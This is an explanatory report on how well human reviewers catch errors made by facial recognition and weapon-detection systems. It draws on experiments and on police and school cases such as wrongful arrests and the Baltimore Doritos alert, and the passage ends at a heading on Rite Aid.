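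A stricter threshold removes the errors that are easier for people to catch and leaves the harder ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured this with four current commercial algorithms and 801 untrained reviewers. The researchers compared passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and selected pairs of strangers that each algorithm would wrongly match. The pairs for the lower security setting would match at a threshold that allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons, but not at a threshold that allows one per 10,000. The pairs for the higher setting would match at one per 100,000, but not at one per million.

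Reviewers caught 91.5% of the false matches at the lower setting and 79% at the higher one, and wrongly accepted the rest. These figures probably understate how well people do with typical false matches at each setting, because the researchers chose the most similar pairs. But the images were better than most surveillance footage, and the reviewers did not see a verdict from the algorithm, which could have biased them. They were also cautious, and accepted only 67% of the genuine matches. At that rate, a police force would miss a third of the wanted people its software had correctly found, although the study used the genuine matches with the lowest scores.

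At the higher setting, reviewers accepted almost twice as large a share of false matches from one algorithm as from another, even though the algorithms were about equally accurate. So one algorithm's mistakes can be easier for people to notice than another's. Mueller and colleagues found that people's judgments of how similar faces looked correlated only moderately with an algorithm's, so a system can confuse two people who look quite different.

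Reviewers can miss even errors that should be easy to spot. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) placed a simulated system's errors only on pairs of faces that more than 89% of people normally judged correctly. Participants often failed to correct these errors.

### Supervising a stream

The experiments so far asked people to decide about every pair, but someone who supervises an automatic system may have nothing to do for long periods. Research on this kind of work began long before face recognition.

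During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His report, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), describes a test in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second jumps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times every half-hour. They missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the rest of the two-hour session. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports that in earlier experiments, people also became considerably worse at spotting mismatched pairs of faces during a single long session.

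People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools among other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

The evidence on whether people miss more face mismatches when mismatches are rare is less consistent. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that people missed about 25% of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. In an experiment with 78 people who also saw an algorithm's verdicts, Kokje and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy when they made mismatches rarer. But their two low-frequency conditions contained only four and two mismatches,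 too few to rule out a substantial effect. Participants still leaned more towards "match" in those conditions, as in earlier studies. Kokje and colleagues also point out that Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether each answer was right, which may have made the rarity of mismatches more obvious.

The same effect can occur when matches are rare. *You Shall Not Pass*, a 2020 study of fake IDs (unrelated to the survey of software developers with almost the same title), found that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, whether 20% of the pairs were mismatches or 20% were matches.

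In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, described earlier, the amount of control people had strongly affected how well they kept track of the situation. This is a reason to expect a reviewer who approves each alert to be better prepared than one who watches a countdown. But navigation involves a developing situation, while two photographs contain most of what a reviewer needs to compare them. Losing track probably matters more when a control room is following a suspected intruder than when a reviewer is checking a single face match.

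*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and the related problem of complacency. Complacency, or checking a system too little, appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias.

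When an alert stands unless the reviewer vetoes it, there may be no record of whether the reviewer looked at it. It can then be hard to tell whether a reviewer missed a mistake by trusting the system or by not looking. Better photographs might help a reviewer who compared the faces and believed the system, while fewer other duties might help one who was answering the phone.

### The accuracy paradox

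As a system becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer and harder to notice. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 alerts in a ten-hour day. If one in ten is false, the reviewer sees a false alert about every 20 minutes. If one in 1,000 is false, the reviewer sees one every three or four working days, after coming to trust the system over hundreds of correct alerts. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot because they involve closer lookalikes.

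A more accurate system can still cause much less harm overall, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between different people. At a threshold that allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them let 85 through. At a threshold that allows one per 100,000, it produces only ten, and even reviewers who accept 21% let only about two through. But reviewers are less likely to catch the mistake when someone is wrongly flagged under the stricter threshold. An organisation that relies on reviewers to protect that person would be wrong to treat the system's higher accuracy as evidence that the human check works well.

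Whether errors are rare depends on what the reviewer sees. At the stadium, very few of the people scanned triggered false alerts, but on the day when only two banned supporters came, most of the alerts were false. A reviewer that day would have little reason to assume an alert was correct, and might start rejecting genuine matches. The paradox applies most strongly to systems whose alerts are nearly always right.

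### What carries over to a veto

Participants in these face experiments had to answer for every pair. None of them had a veto over an action that would otherwise go ahead, so their role was closer to human support or human-in-the-loop oversight. Telling two strangers apart should be equally difficult under either arrangement, but the error rates may differ.

Edakoth and colleagues, like Howard and colleagues, let people answer "I am not sure" and counted this as "different". That suits a gate that needs approval, because a reviewer who isn't sure can decline to press "confirm". At a gate with a countdown, an unsure reviewer may still be looking at the photographs when it locks. The detection rate *d* could therefore be lower under a veto than under approval, even for the same reviewer and the same faces. These experiments didn't measure the difference.

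| Finding | How researchers tested it | Does it apply to a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| False matches are harder to catch at stricter thresholds | Judgements of face pairs | Very likely, though the catch rates may differ |
| A "same" verdict makes people accept more matches | Judgements of labelled face pairs | Very likely, because an alert is such a verdict |
| People miss rare mismatches more often | Object searches and ID checks, with mixed results for faces | Probably, where most alerts are correct |
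| Limited viewing time makes people rely more on the system | Face pairs shown for two to ten seconds, with unlimited time to answer | Probably, but a countdown also limits the time to answer |
| Attention declines during a long watch | A moving pointer, and long sessions of face matching | An extrapolation for reviewers who see only occasional alerts |
| People who have lost track recover slowly after a failure | A navigation task | An extrapolation, more plausible for unfolding events than for face matches |

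### Choosing and training reviewers

Choosing people who are good at the task has produced some of the largest gains. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave the passport-list test to seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The super-recognisers scored 76%, specialist examiners 69% and students 46%. On a difficult test with pairs of photographs, super-recognisers scored 97%, examiners 90% and students 82%. Because there were so few super-recognisers, their lead over the examiners could be due to chance, but their lead over the students was clear.

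White and colleagues recommend testing staff on simulations of their actual work. This makes sense because passport officers' scores varied widely, and years of service didn't predict them.

The examiners' results don't establish that training works, because the examiners may have been better to begin with or have learned from colleagues and feedback. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites research showing that the benefits of training are small and inconsistent. However, Edakoth and colleagues cite evidence that beginners become more accurate when they learn to concentrate on particular facial features.

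Skill at recognising faces doesn't remove bias, however. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), participants leaned towards the decision of a fictional super-recogniser who had supposedly already seen the images, and those with better face recognition ability were no less affected.

### Hiding the score

A similarity score could bias a reviewer or warn them that a match is weak. Stewart and Kukucka tested for bias by asking 149 people to compare an image of a robber with three candidates. All three were presumably innocent, and the researchers randomly assigned them confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, participants rated the candidate with the highest score 4.2 on average and the one with the lowest score 3.2. But the scores didn't affect whom they identified as the robber. Almost three quarters of participants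 picked one of the three candidates, and their picks were split about evenly among them.

Biographical details affected identifications more than scores did. In a second task, the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes before received 51% of the identifications, while the other two received 26% and 23%. The two tasks used different faces, so they don't show for certain that a criminal record is more misleading than a score. They suggest hiding such details from reviewers until they have compared the faces.

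In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), 180 participants looked for a face in lists of 50, modelled on those that Italian police use. Hiding the similarity percentages made no significant difference to accuracy, and telling participants to ignore them didn't significantly improve it. The layout mattered more. Participants were right 67% of the time when a screen showed several faces in a grid, and about 57% when it showed one at a time.

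Showing the score can even help. In an experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw only a "match" or "mismatch" verdict leaned further towards "match" than people who saw a score, because a score can show that a match barely passed the threshold. Only 10% of the pairs were mismatches, so this bias led people to miss more of them. The system in that experiment made no errors, though. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, with 75 people, adding scores to the verdicts made people more accurate when the algorithm was right but didn't help them catch its mistakes.

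These results give little support for hiding the score alone. The verdict biases reviewers more than the score does, and it is hard to hide because reviewers know that every pair they receive has triggered an alert. An operator could hide it by mixing in pairs that didn't.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer should catch some of the first one's mistakes. If each of two reviewers accepted 21% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would accept only about 4%. The real figure would be higher, because a very close resemblance is likely to fool both.

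If either reviewer can reject a match, this protection also causes more genuine matches to be rejected. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, reviewers accepted 67% of genuine matches. Two reviewers with that rate would both accept 45% of genuine matches if their errors were independent.

The influence of the fictional super-recogniser suggests that a second reviewer should not know what the first decided. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this blind check, although they didn't test it. The two-stage review at UK ports is not blind, because the immigration officer sees only alerts that a police officer has already judged to be apparent matches. It would be blind only if the police officer also passed on some rejected alerts without marking them as rejected.

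Phillips and colleagues provide better evidence for independent review. When they averaged the ratings of examiners who had worked separately, accuracy rose with each additional examiner. But to veto an alert, two reviewers would both have to finish before the veto window closed, so an operator with few staff might have to choose between checking some alerts twice and checking more of them once.

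### Planting test cases

An operator can also add test alerts whose correct answers it already knows. White and colleagues suggested planting known matches in candidate lists to measure how often staff miss them at work, and Stewart and Kukucka suggested including faces of people known to be innocent. Neither group tested the idea.

The best evidence that such cases might improve performance comes from searches for objects. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but a series of short retraining periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback on each answer worked. People then kept a better threshold for deciding that a target was present when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Applying this to face-match alerts is an extrapolation,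 but an operator could easily try it at the start of a shift and after breaks.

Spreading test cases through the day would take more time. The reviewer who sees 300 alerts a day, of which one in 1,000 is false, would need about 33 planted false alerts a day for a tenth of all alerts to be false. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take over an hour. Even then, mismatches would be only as common as in the condition where Papesh and Goldinger's participants missed nearly half of them.

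Far fewer planted cases would be enough to estimate *d* over several months, as long as they were realistic. The operator should use close lookalikes that its own software has wrongly matched at its current threshold, much as Edakoth and colleagues did. Reviewers would catch almost all randomly paired faces, which would make them appear better than they are. In an on-the-loop system, the planted alerts must also be disconnected from the gate, so that a reviewer who misses one doesn't shut out a real person.

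## What has the human check done in police facial recognition?

Police forces nearly always have a person check the software's match before officers stop or arrest anyone. In practice, this person has sometimes caught the software's mistakes and sometimes repeated them, and some police units have skipped the check. Mistakes have had the worst consequences after retrospective searches, where a match can lead to an arrest months after a crime. Mistakes from live cameras have mostly been resolved sooner, because officers can talk to the person they stop on the spot.

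### The London trials

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six tests and published their findings in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

The system raised 42 alerts that could be assessed. Operators looked at the paired images and dismissed 16 as not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one. Only eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were therefore confirmed correct, though nobody checked the identity of the 16 people operators dismissed or the four lost in the crowd.

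These numbers suggest that the operators caught at most about 53% of the false alerts. This assumes that all 16 dismissed alerts were false and the four lost people were all correct matches. In that case, there were 30 false alerts, and operators stopped 16 of them before an officer approached anyone. In the experiments described earlier, people also missed up to about half of the mismatched faces, but they judged still photographs at a desk. The London operators worked with a moving crowd and had to decide before the person walked out of reach.

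Besides time pressure, another problem was what Fussey and Murray described as a presumption in favour of intervening: officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone unless there was a reason not to. Officers on the street sometimes set off before the operators had finished their assessment. On paper, a person was in the loop because the stop needed a human decision, but in those cases the operator's judgement came too late to work as a veto.

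Police also stopped some people over matters the courts had already dealt with, because the watchlist was out of date. Comparing photographs could not have revealed this.

The Metropolitan Police rejected the report's tone and said its system made a mistake about once in every 1,000 cases. That figure and the report's can both be right, because the force divided false alerts by all the faces scanned, while Fussey and Murray divided correct matches by alerts.

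### London since the trials

The software has improved much since then. In its annual report on live facial recognition for the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted 3,147,436 faces scanned in 203 deployments, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. It classed ten of the alerts as false, which is about one in every 208 alerts and one for every 315,000 faces scanned. The rate per face is some 30 times lower than in the stadium example.

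Fewer than half of the alerts ended in an arrest, but an alert can be correct without leading to one. The force also uses its watchlists to find people who must obey court conditions, such as registered sex offenders, and officers may check on them and let them go.

An officer who approved every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time, so the low error rate isn't evidence that the officers' check works. There were ten false alerts in 203 deployments, so an officer who worked 20 deployments could expect to see only one. People are likely to trust a system that makes mistakes this rarely and to miss the mistakes when they happen.

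Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force said that the demographic imbalances in its results were not statistically significant. Whether that holds for these ten alerts depends on who was at risk of a false alert, which is hard to establish because the software deletes the data of people it doesn't match. Black people make up about 13.5% of London's population, but their share of the crowd varies between deployments. The make-up of the watchlist also affects who is at risk, because the software tends to confuse people with others of the same ethnic group. If each false alert independently had a 50% chance of falling on a Black person, eight or more out of ten would do so about 5% of the time. With a 40% chance, this would happen about 1% of the time. The imbalance is hard to attribute to chance unless Black people made up around half of those at risk, but ten cases are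 too few to measure the size of any bias.

In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. Thompson, later a claimant in the High Court challenge mentioned earlier, told the BBC that officers kept him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints, and let him go after he showed them a photograph of his passport. The human check worked in the sense that nobody arrested him, but Thompson had to convince officers who were already inclined to believe the match.

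### Western Australia in 2026

A five-month trial in Western Australia produced a similar dispute about error rates. McConvey's *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (2026) identifies the software police used as a product of the Japanese company NEC. According to figures the police gave to the Guardian, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), cameras on or near marked police vehicles scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments. Police made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts.

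The police put the error rate at 0.00065%, which is the nine wrong alerts divided by the number of faces. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputed that calculation. The system raised 292 alerts, according to EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified*, so about 3.1% of the alerts were wrong, more than six times the share in London.

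The police commissioner, Col Blanch, stressed that none of the nine people was arrested or complained, but he also said that each false alert led to an interaction with the police. If officers reviewed every alert before approaching anyone, the review caught none of the nine mistakes. Officers discovered the mistakes only when face to face with the person.

Another possible explanation is that the police counted an alert as incorrect only after an officer had spoken to the person, which would leave out any false alerts that officers dismissed on screen. The published outcomes suggest that there were few of these. Besides the arrests, the police said that alerts led them to 146 registered sex offenders and ten people who needed a welfare check. With the nine mistakes, that makes 287 outcomes for 292 alerts, so officers dismissed at most five if each outcome came from a different alert. EconoTimes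 notes that the police didn't specify how the arrests related to the alerts, so some outcomes may overlap and the number dismissed could be higher.

At the Perth Royal Show, three operations scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts. Officers had ample time to compare each pair of photographs carefully, so a shortage of reviewers is unlikely to explain much. It seems more plausible that the two people looked very alike, or that an officer found it easier to ask the person than to study the images. Asking is a reasonable way to settle a doubtful match, but it puts some of the burden of the system's errors on the people it wrongly flags.

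### Alerts sent straight to the street

New Orleans removed a human check that its own rules required. A 2022 city ordinance allowed the police to use facial recognition only to look for particular suspects in serious cases. Officers had to send an image to a state centre for trained examiners to compare the faces, and at least two examiners had to agree before officers received a name.

The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that officers had also received alerts, from early 2023, from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras. When a camera matched a passer-by with Project NOLA's watchlist, an app sent the alert and the person's location directly to officers' phones. The newspaper linked the arrangement to at least 34 arrests. The police department included none of these cases in its required reports to the city council on facial recognition. Superintendent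 Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025 and ordered a review.

An officer still decided whether to make each arrest, so a police force could truthfully say of either the official route or the Project NOLA route that a human makes the final decision. Both were human support by the definitions used here. But in the official route two specialists had to judge the faces in an office, while in the Project NOLA route a patrol officer had to judge them on a phone as the person was walking away.

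The missing reports make it difficult to judge how well the officers did. In the 34 arrests, officers acted on an alert. Estimating how often the system flagged the wrong person would also require records of the alerts officers ignored and the stops that ended without an arrest.

### Searches in England and Wales

After a live alert, an officer can often check within minutes whether the person is the one named on the watchlist, usually from identity documents. A retrospective search starts with an image of an unknown person, often from a crime scene, and returns the names of people who look similar. Proof of identity doesn't show whether any of them is the person in the image. To clear them, someone has to find out where they were at the time, which takes effort and may be impossible months later.

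Police therefore treat the result as intelligence, which suggests where to look, rather than as evidence that can justify an arrest. In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported that some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. The Guardian reported the findings, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) summarises them.

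Other investigators made too few enquiries to support a possible match. In a few cases, officers "relied too heavily" on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors warned that this could lead to wrongful arrests. They also found that the algorithm more often wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities.

Mistakes also started before the search, when some users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. Software that returns a ranked list will still offer candidates for a bad image, and a second reviewer must compare them with the same image the first reviewer used. The most effective human check may be to refuse to run the search.

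The account of the inspection in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) gives a total of 291,341 searches by UK police. At that volume, even rare misuse affects many people. If officers relied too heavily on the result in one search out of 1,000, there would be about 290 such cases.

The threshold partly determines how many doubtful candidates reach an investigator. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the threshold for searches of the Police National Database, which includes custody photographs, after learning that the software was biased. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the leaders reversed the change the next month. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory had found that, at one of the lower settings, searches wrongly returned a candidate for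 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The forces were in effect relying on investigators to remove the additional false candidates, and according to the inspectorate some of those investigators didn't know this was their job.

### Missing signatures in New York

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has a stricter written procedure. Detectives should receive a match only after a colleague of the analyst has checked it and a supervisor has approved it. In November 2026, the city's Department of Investigation reported that the NYPD largely complied with the city's law on surveillance technology but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

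About a third of the searches by the NYPD's Intelligence Division went ahead without the supervisor's review. The number of searches is unclear because two accounts from CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, conflict. *Biometrics* (2026) attributes some 26,000 searches in 2025 to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, while *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes all 26,000 to the Intelligence Division. If the second account is right, roughly 8,700 searches lacked the review, but if the first is right, the 26,000 figure can't be used to estimate the number.

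A large share of one unit's work lacked the review, a safeguard the department had relied on when describing its system to the public, though a missing review doesn't show that a match was wrong. The missing reviews also suggest that the software didn't require approval. If it had withheld each result until a supervisor pressed "approve", staff couldn't have forgotten to ask for a review, although supervisors could still have approved results carelessly.

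Investigators also reportedly searched with photographs of well-known people in place of suspects, contrary to the department's policy. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie, then a researcher at Georgetown University, describes an earlier case in New York. A camera had recorded a man stealing beer, but the image was too poor to produce a useful match. Detectives thought he resembled the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson, picked a candidate from the results and made an arrest. A reviewer who compared that candidate with the searched photograph would have been judging how much he looked like Harrelson, so even a careful check couldn't have corrected the mistake of using another person's photograph.

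### One arrest, step by step

In February 2025, a man exposed himself to a woman in a Manhattan building. Police arrested Trevis Williams in the case that April. The New York Times reconstructed the investigation in August. Software compared a grainy security camera image with police photographs and returned six candidates, including Williams. The woman then picked him out of a set of photographs, although she had described a man about five foot six and Williams is six foot two.

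Several people could have stopped the error before or soon after the arrest.

| Who | What they could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who reviewed the six candidates | Whether the image was clear enough, and whether none of the six was the man | The analyst passed on Williams as a possible match, with a warning that it was only a lead |
| The detective | Williams's height, weight and whereabouts | The detective showed his photograph to the victim |
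| The victim | Whether any of the men in the photographs was the offender | She identified Williams |
| The officers who arrested and questioned him | Whether a man eight inches taller could be the person described | Williams spent two days in custody |
| The prosecutors | The defence's evidence that he was elsewhere | They continued the case |

Diane Akerman, Williams's lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence offered evidence that Williams was nowhere near the scene. They dropped the charges in July, after his phone's location data placed him elsewhere.

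The analyst had only two pictures to compare, and a face doesn't show how tall someone is. A supervisor looking at the same pictures would have had no more information. The detective was the first person who could have noticed the difference in height, because the detective had the victim's description and could look up Williams's details. Checking one against the other would have taken a few minutes and required no skill at comparing faces.

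Showing Williams's photograph to the victim was a weak test of the software's match, though it looked like an independent one. A witness guessing at random among six photographs would pick any given person one time in six. But the software had selected Williams from a large database because he resembled the man on camera. If the others in the set fitted only a general description, he was likely to look more like the offender than they did, so a witness trying hard to remember would be more likely to pick him. The same resemblance could therefore explain both the software's match and the victim's choice.

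The human check was even weaker in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams (no relation to Trevis) in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. The "witness" who picked out his photograph was a security contractor who had seen the theft only on surveillance video, so the contractor was repeating the software's comparison with the same footage.

### The Jacksonville arrests

Several wrongful arrests since 2023 began with investigations in and around Jacksonville, Florida. Police arrested a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon lives in Fort Myers and told police he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). In June 2026 he sued the Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office.

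His address made him an unlikely suspect, though it didn't prove his innocence, since he could have traveled. Before arresting him, officers had an obvious reason to ask whether there was any sign, apart from his face, that he was in Jacksonville Beach that day. A search of a local list of suspects would rarely produce a candidate from so far away, but a search of a large database often can. The further a search reaches, the more weight the investigator should give to evidence of where the person was.

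Another man, from North Carolina, spent more than 50 days in jail for a crime in Jacksonville that he did not commit. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited a facial recognition match before they dropped the charges. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a man the article calls "Nick". A flawed investigation by sheriff's officers cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. After he was cleared, a judge ordered the authorities to remove the case from his record, but a police report that should have been removed was still there.

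A person eventually corrected the mistake in each of these cases, so the arrests were reversible by the standard used for the locked gate or the frozen account. But the correction could not undo 50 days in jail, and the paperwork remained even after an order to erase it.

### Where the check worked and where it repeated the match

The human check has worked best when the reviewer had information that the software lacked. The officers who spoke to the nine people in Western Australia saw them in person and probably had an identity card to check. Operators in the London trials caught at most about half of the false alerts by looking at the same images the software used, and identity checks then exposed 14 more. The identity checks were more reliable because they used different information, but they came after police had stopped the person.

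Retrospective searches offer fewer such opportunities by default. If an analyst, a colleague and a supervisor all look at the same two photographs, their three approvals provide little more evidence than one. A witness who chooses the software's lookalike also adds little evidence. The investigator has to find information that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records, a work rota or a fingerprint.

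In January 2025, the Washington Post published *Arrested by AI*, an investigation into how often police make arrests based on facial recognition alone. Of 23 US police departments with detailed records, 15 had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules. One police report called an unsupported result a "100% match". The journalists looked for departments with good records, so the figures aren't an estimate for the whole country.

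Detroit agreed to stricter rules in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams. Its police may not arrest someone based on a facial recognition result alone, and they may not rely on a photo lineup that directly follows from one unless they also have independent evidence. The lineup rule matters most because, without it, police could satisfy a ban on arrests based "solely" on a match by finding a witness who picks out the same lookalike. Detroit had already restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions in 2019. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports only nine searches in the latest year it covers.

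With only nine searches a year, an investigator can pursue each one properly, but Detroit gives up most of the leads the software could provide, some of which would have been correct. Nine searches are also too few to show whether the new rule prevents wrongful arrests, because even careless officers might make no serious mistake in nine attempts.

### "Only a lead"

The police argue that these arrests are failures of investigation and that a match, properly used, is no different from a tip. NYPD policy calls a match "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest". The department says it doesn't arrest people on the basis of a match alone, according to Particle News' *City watchdog urged to probe NYPD facial recognition after wrongful arrest*. Anonymous callers can also name the wrong person, and nobody proposes to ban tips for that reason. Witnesses who identify strangers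 from memory make mistakes too, and police relied on them long before facial recognition existed.

The technology also helps catch people who have committed serious crimes. The British Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits it with helping police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, and promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog. The 962 arrests in London came with ten known false alerts. Few other police methods for finding suspects in a crowd probably have such a low rate of known errors, and a stop based on an officer's memory of a briefing photograph would leave no figures to compare.

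Critics accept that a match should be only a lead, but say officers don't treat it as one. Guariglia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police have repeatedly shown they can't be trusted with the technology. A warning at the top of a result did not protect Trevis Williams. Unlike an anonymous tip, a match also comes with a photograph that resembles the offender, which can persuade the detective and then the witness.

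The Legal Aid Society (2025) asked the city's inspector general to investigate whether an NYPD intelligence unit was avoiding the required records and getting other agencies, including the fire department, to run searches for it. If so, a rule that binds the NYPD's main unit would have little effect on matches from elsewhere. The Society's letter cited a New York judge's warning that fairness could be lost without transparency.

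The two sides also disagree about how common wrongful arrests are. CBS News counts more than a dozen in the United States in recent years, and the Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven in New York in five years. Both numbers are tiny compared with tens of thousands of searches, but they include only cases where the accused person learned that police had used facial recognition and could show that the match was wrong. Williams had his phone's location data. Someone who had been home alone with their phone off might have accepted a plea bargain, and the police would have recorded a successful identification.

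Guariglia's objection would remain even if the counts were complete and the errors disappeared. The Electronic Frontier Foundation considers face recognition too dangerous for police to use because they could use even a perfectly accurate system to follow people who have done nothing wrong. Having a reviewer compare two photographs doesn't address that objection.

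## What happens when schools, shops and platforms monitor people automatically?

Schools, shops and online platforms also act on alerts, but they usually have less training than police forces and keep fewer records of what happened. Staff at a Maryland school district, an American pharmacy chain and French transport operators saw alerts before anyone acted on them. Instagram suspended a user first, and he had to ask for a review afterwards.

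### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. Omnilert, software connected to the school's cameras to detect objects resembling firearms, flagged something in his hand. About 20 minutes later, police arrived with guns drawn. According to ABC 17 News, Allen told a local television station that he first thought, "was I about to die?"

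Under the stated procedure, two groups had to agree before the police heard about an alert. Omnilert's monitoring staff review what the software flags and decide whether to forward it, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?* The school district's safety department then validates or cancels the alert, and notifies the police only if it validates it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The times below come from the same update.

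| Time | What happened | Who knew there was no gun |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert | None of the officials |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the images and cancelled the alert | Those three, and anyone who read the cancellation |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct | Still not the principal |
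| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, looking for "a suspicious person with a weapon" | Apparently none of the officers at the scene |

The safety officials reached the right answer within two minutes. But The Baltimore Banner reported that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The approval rule covered the safety department's own call to the police, and nothing stopped another recipient from calling them. For the other recipients, the cancellation therefore worked like a veto, because they could treat the alert as live unless they noticed the second message cancelling it.

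The principal didn't notice the cancellation when she opened the link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The state's inspector general for education found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook it. The principal saw it only after the police had searched the school grounds and told her the grounds were clear.

A longer veto window wouldn't have helped, because the cancellation came eleven minutes before the principal's call and seventeen minutes before the first officer arrived. A dispatcher who could see the alert's status might still have recalled the officers, but might not have known to check it, because "a suspicious person with a weapon" doesn't sound like a software alert. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control of alerts once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate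 based on color*.

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, their lawyers recommend logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. Those changes would address this failure more directly than adding another reviewer, since three reviewers had already assessed the alert correctly.

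The principal also had good statistical reason to check before calling. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required police. If both rates apply, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts, fewer than four of which would require police. Matthews points out that the other alerts weren't all mistakes, because some showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. Still, a principal looking at a possible gun would understandably rather call the police needlessly than call too late. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it gave the inspector general no attendance records.

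In practice, the software supported all 15 human recipients, since it couldn't send a police car itself. The district had designed an approval step but distributed the alert in a way that let people bypass that step.

The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software responds to objects and ignores race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Inspecting the software cannot answer that question. Software that ignores race may also have different error rates for different racial groups, so someone would have to measure them.

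Officials say the system has prevented harm. Councilman Julian Jones, who had asked for a review of the incident, said the district and police showed him cases where it provided valuable information. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that a similar system identified six real firearms in another school district. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those guns staff would have found anyway, or how many others the cameras missed. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's weapon. If so, reviewers would have had no alert to check.

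### Rite Aid's instructions to staff

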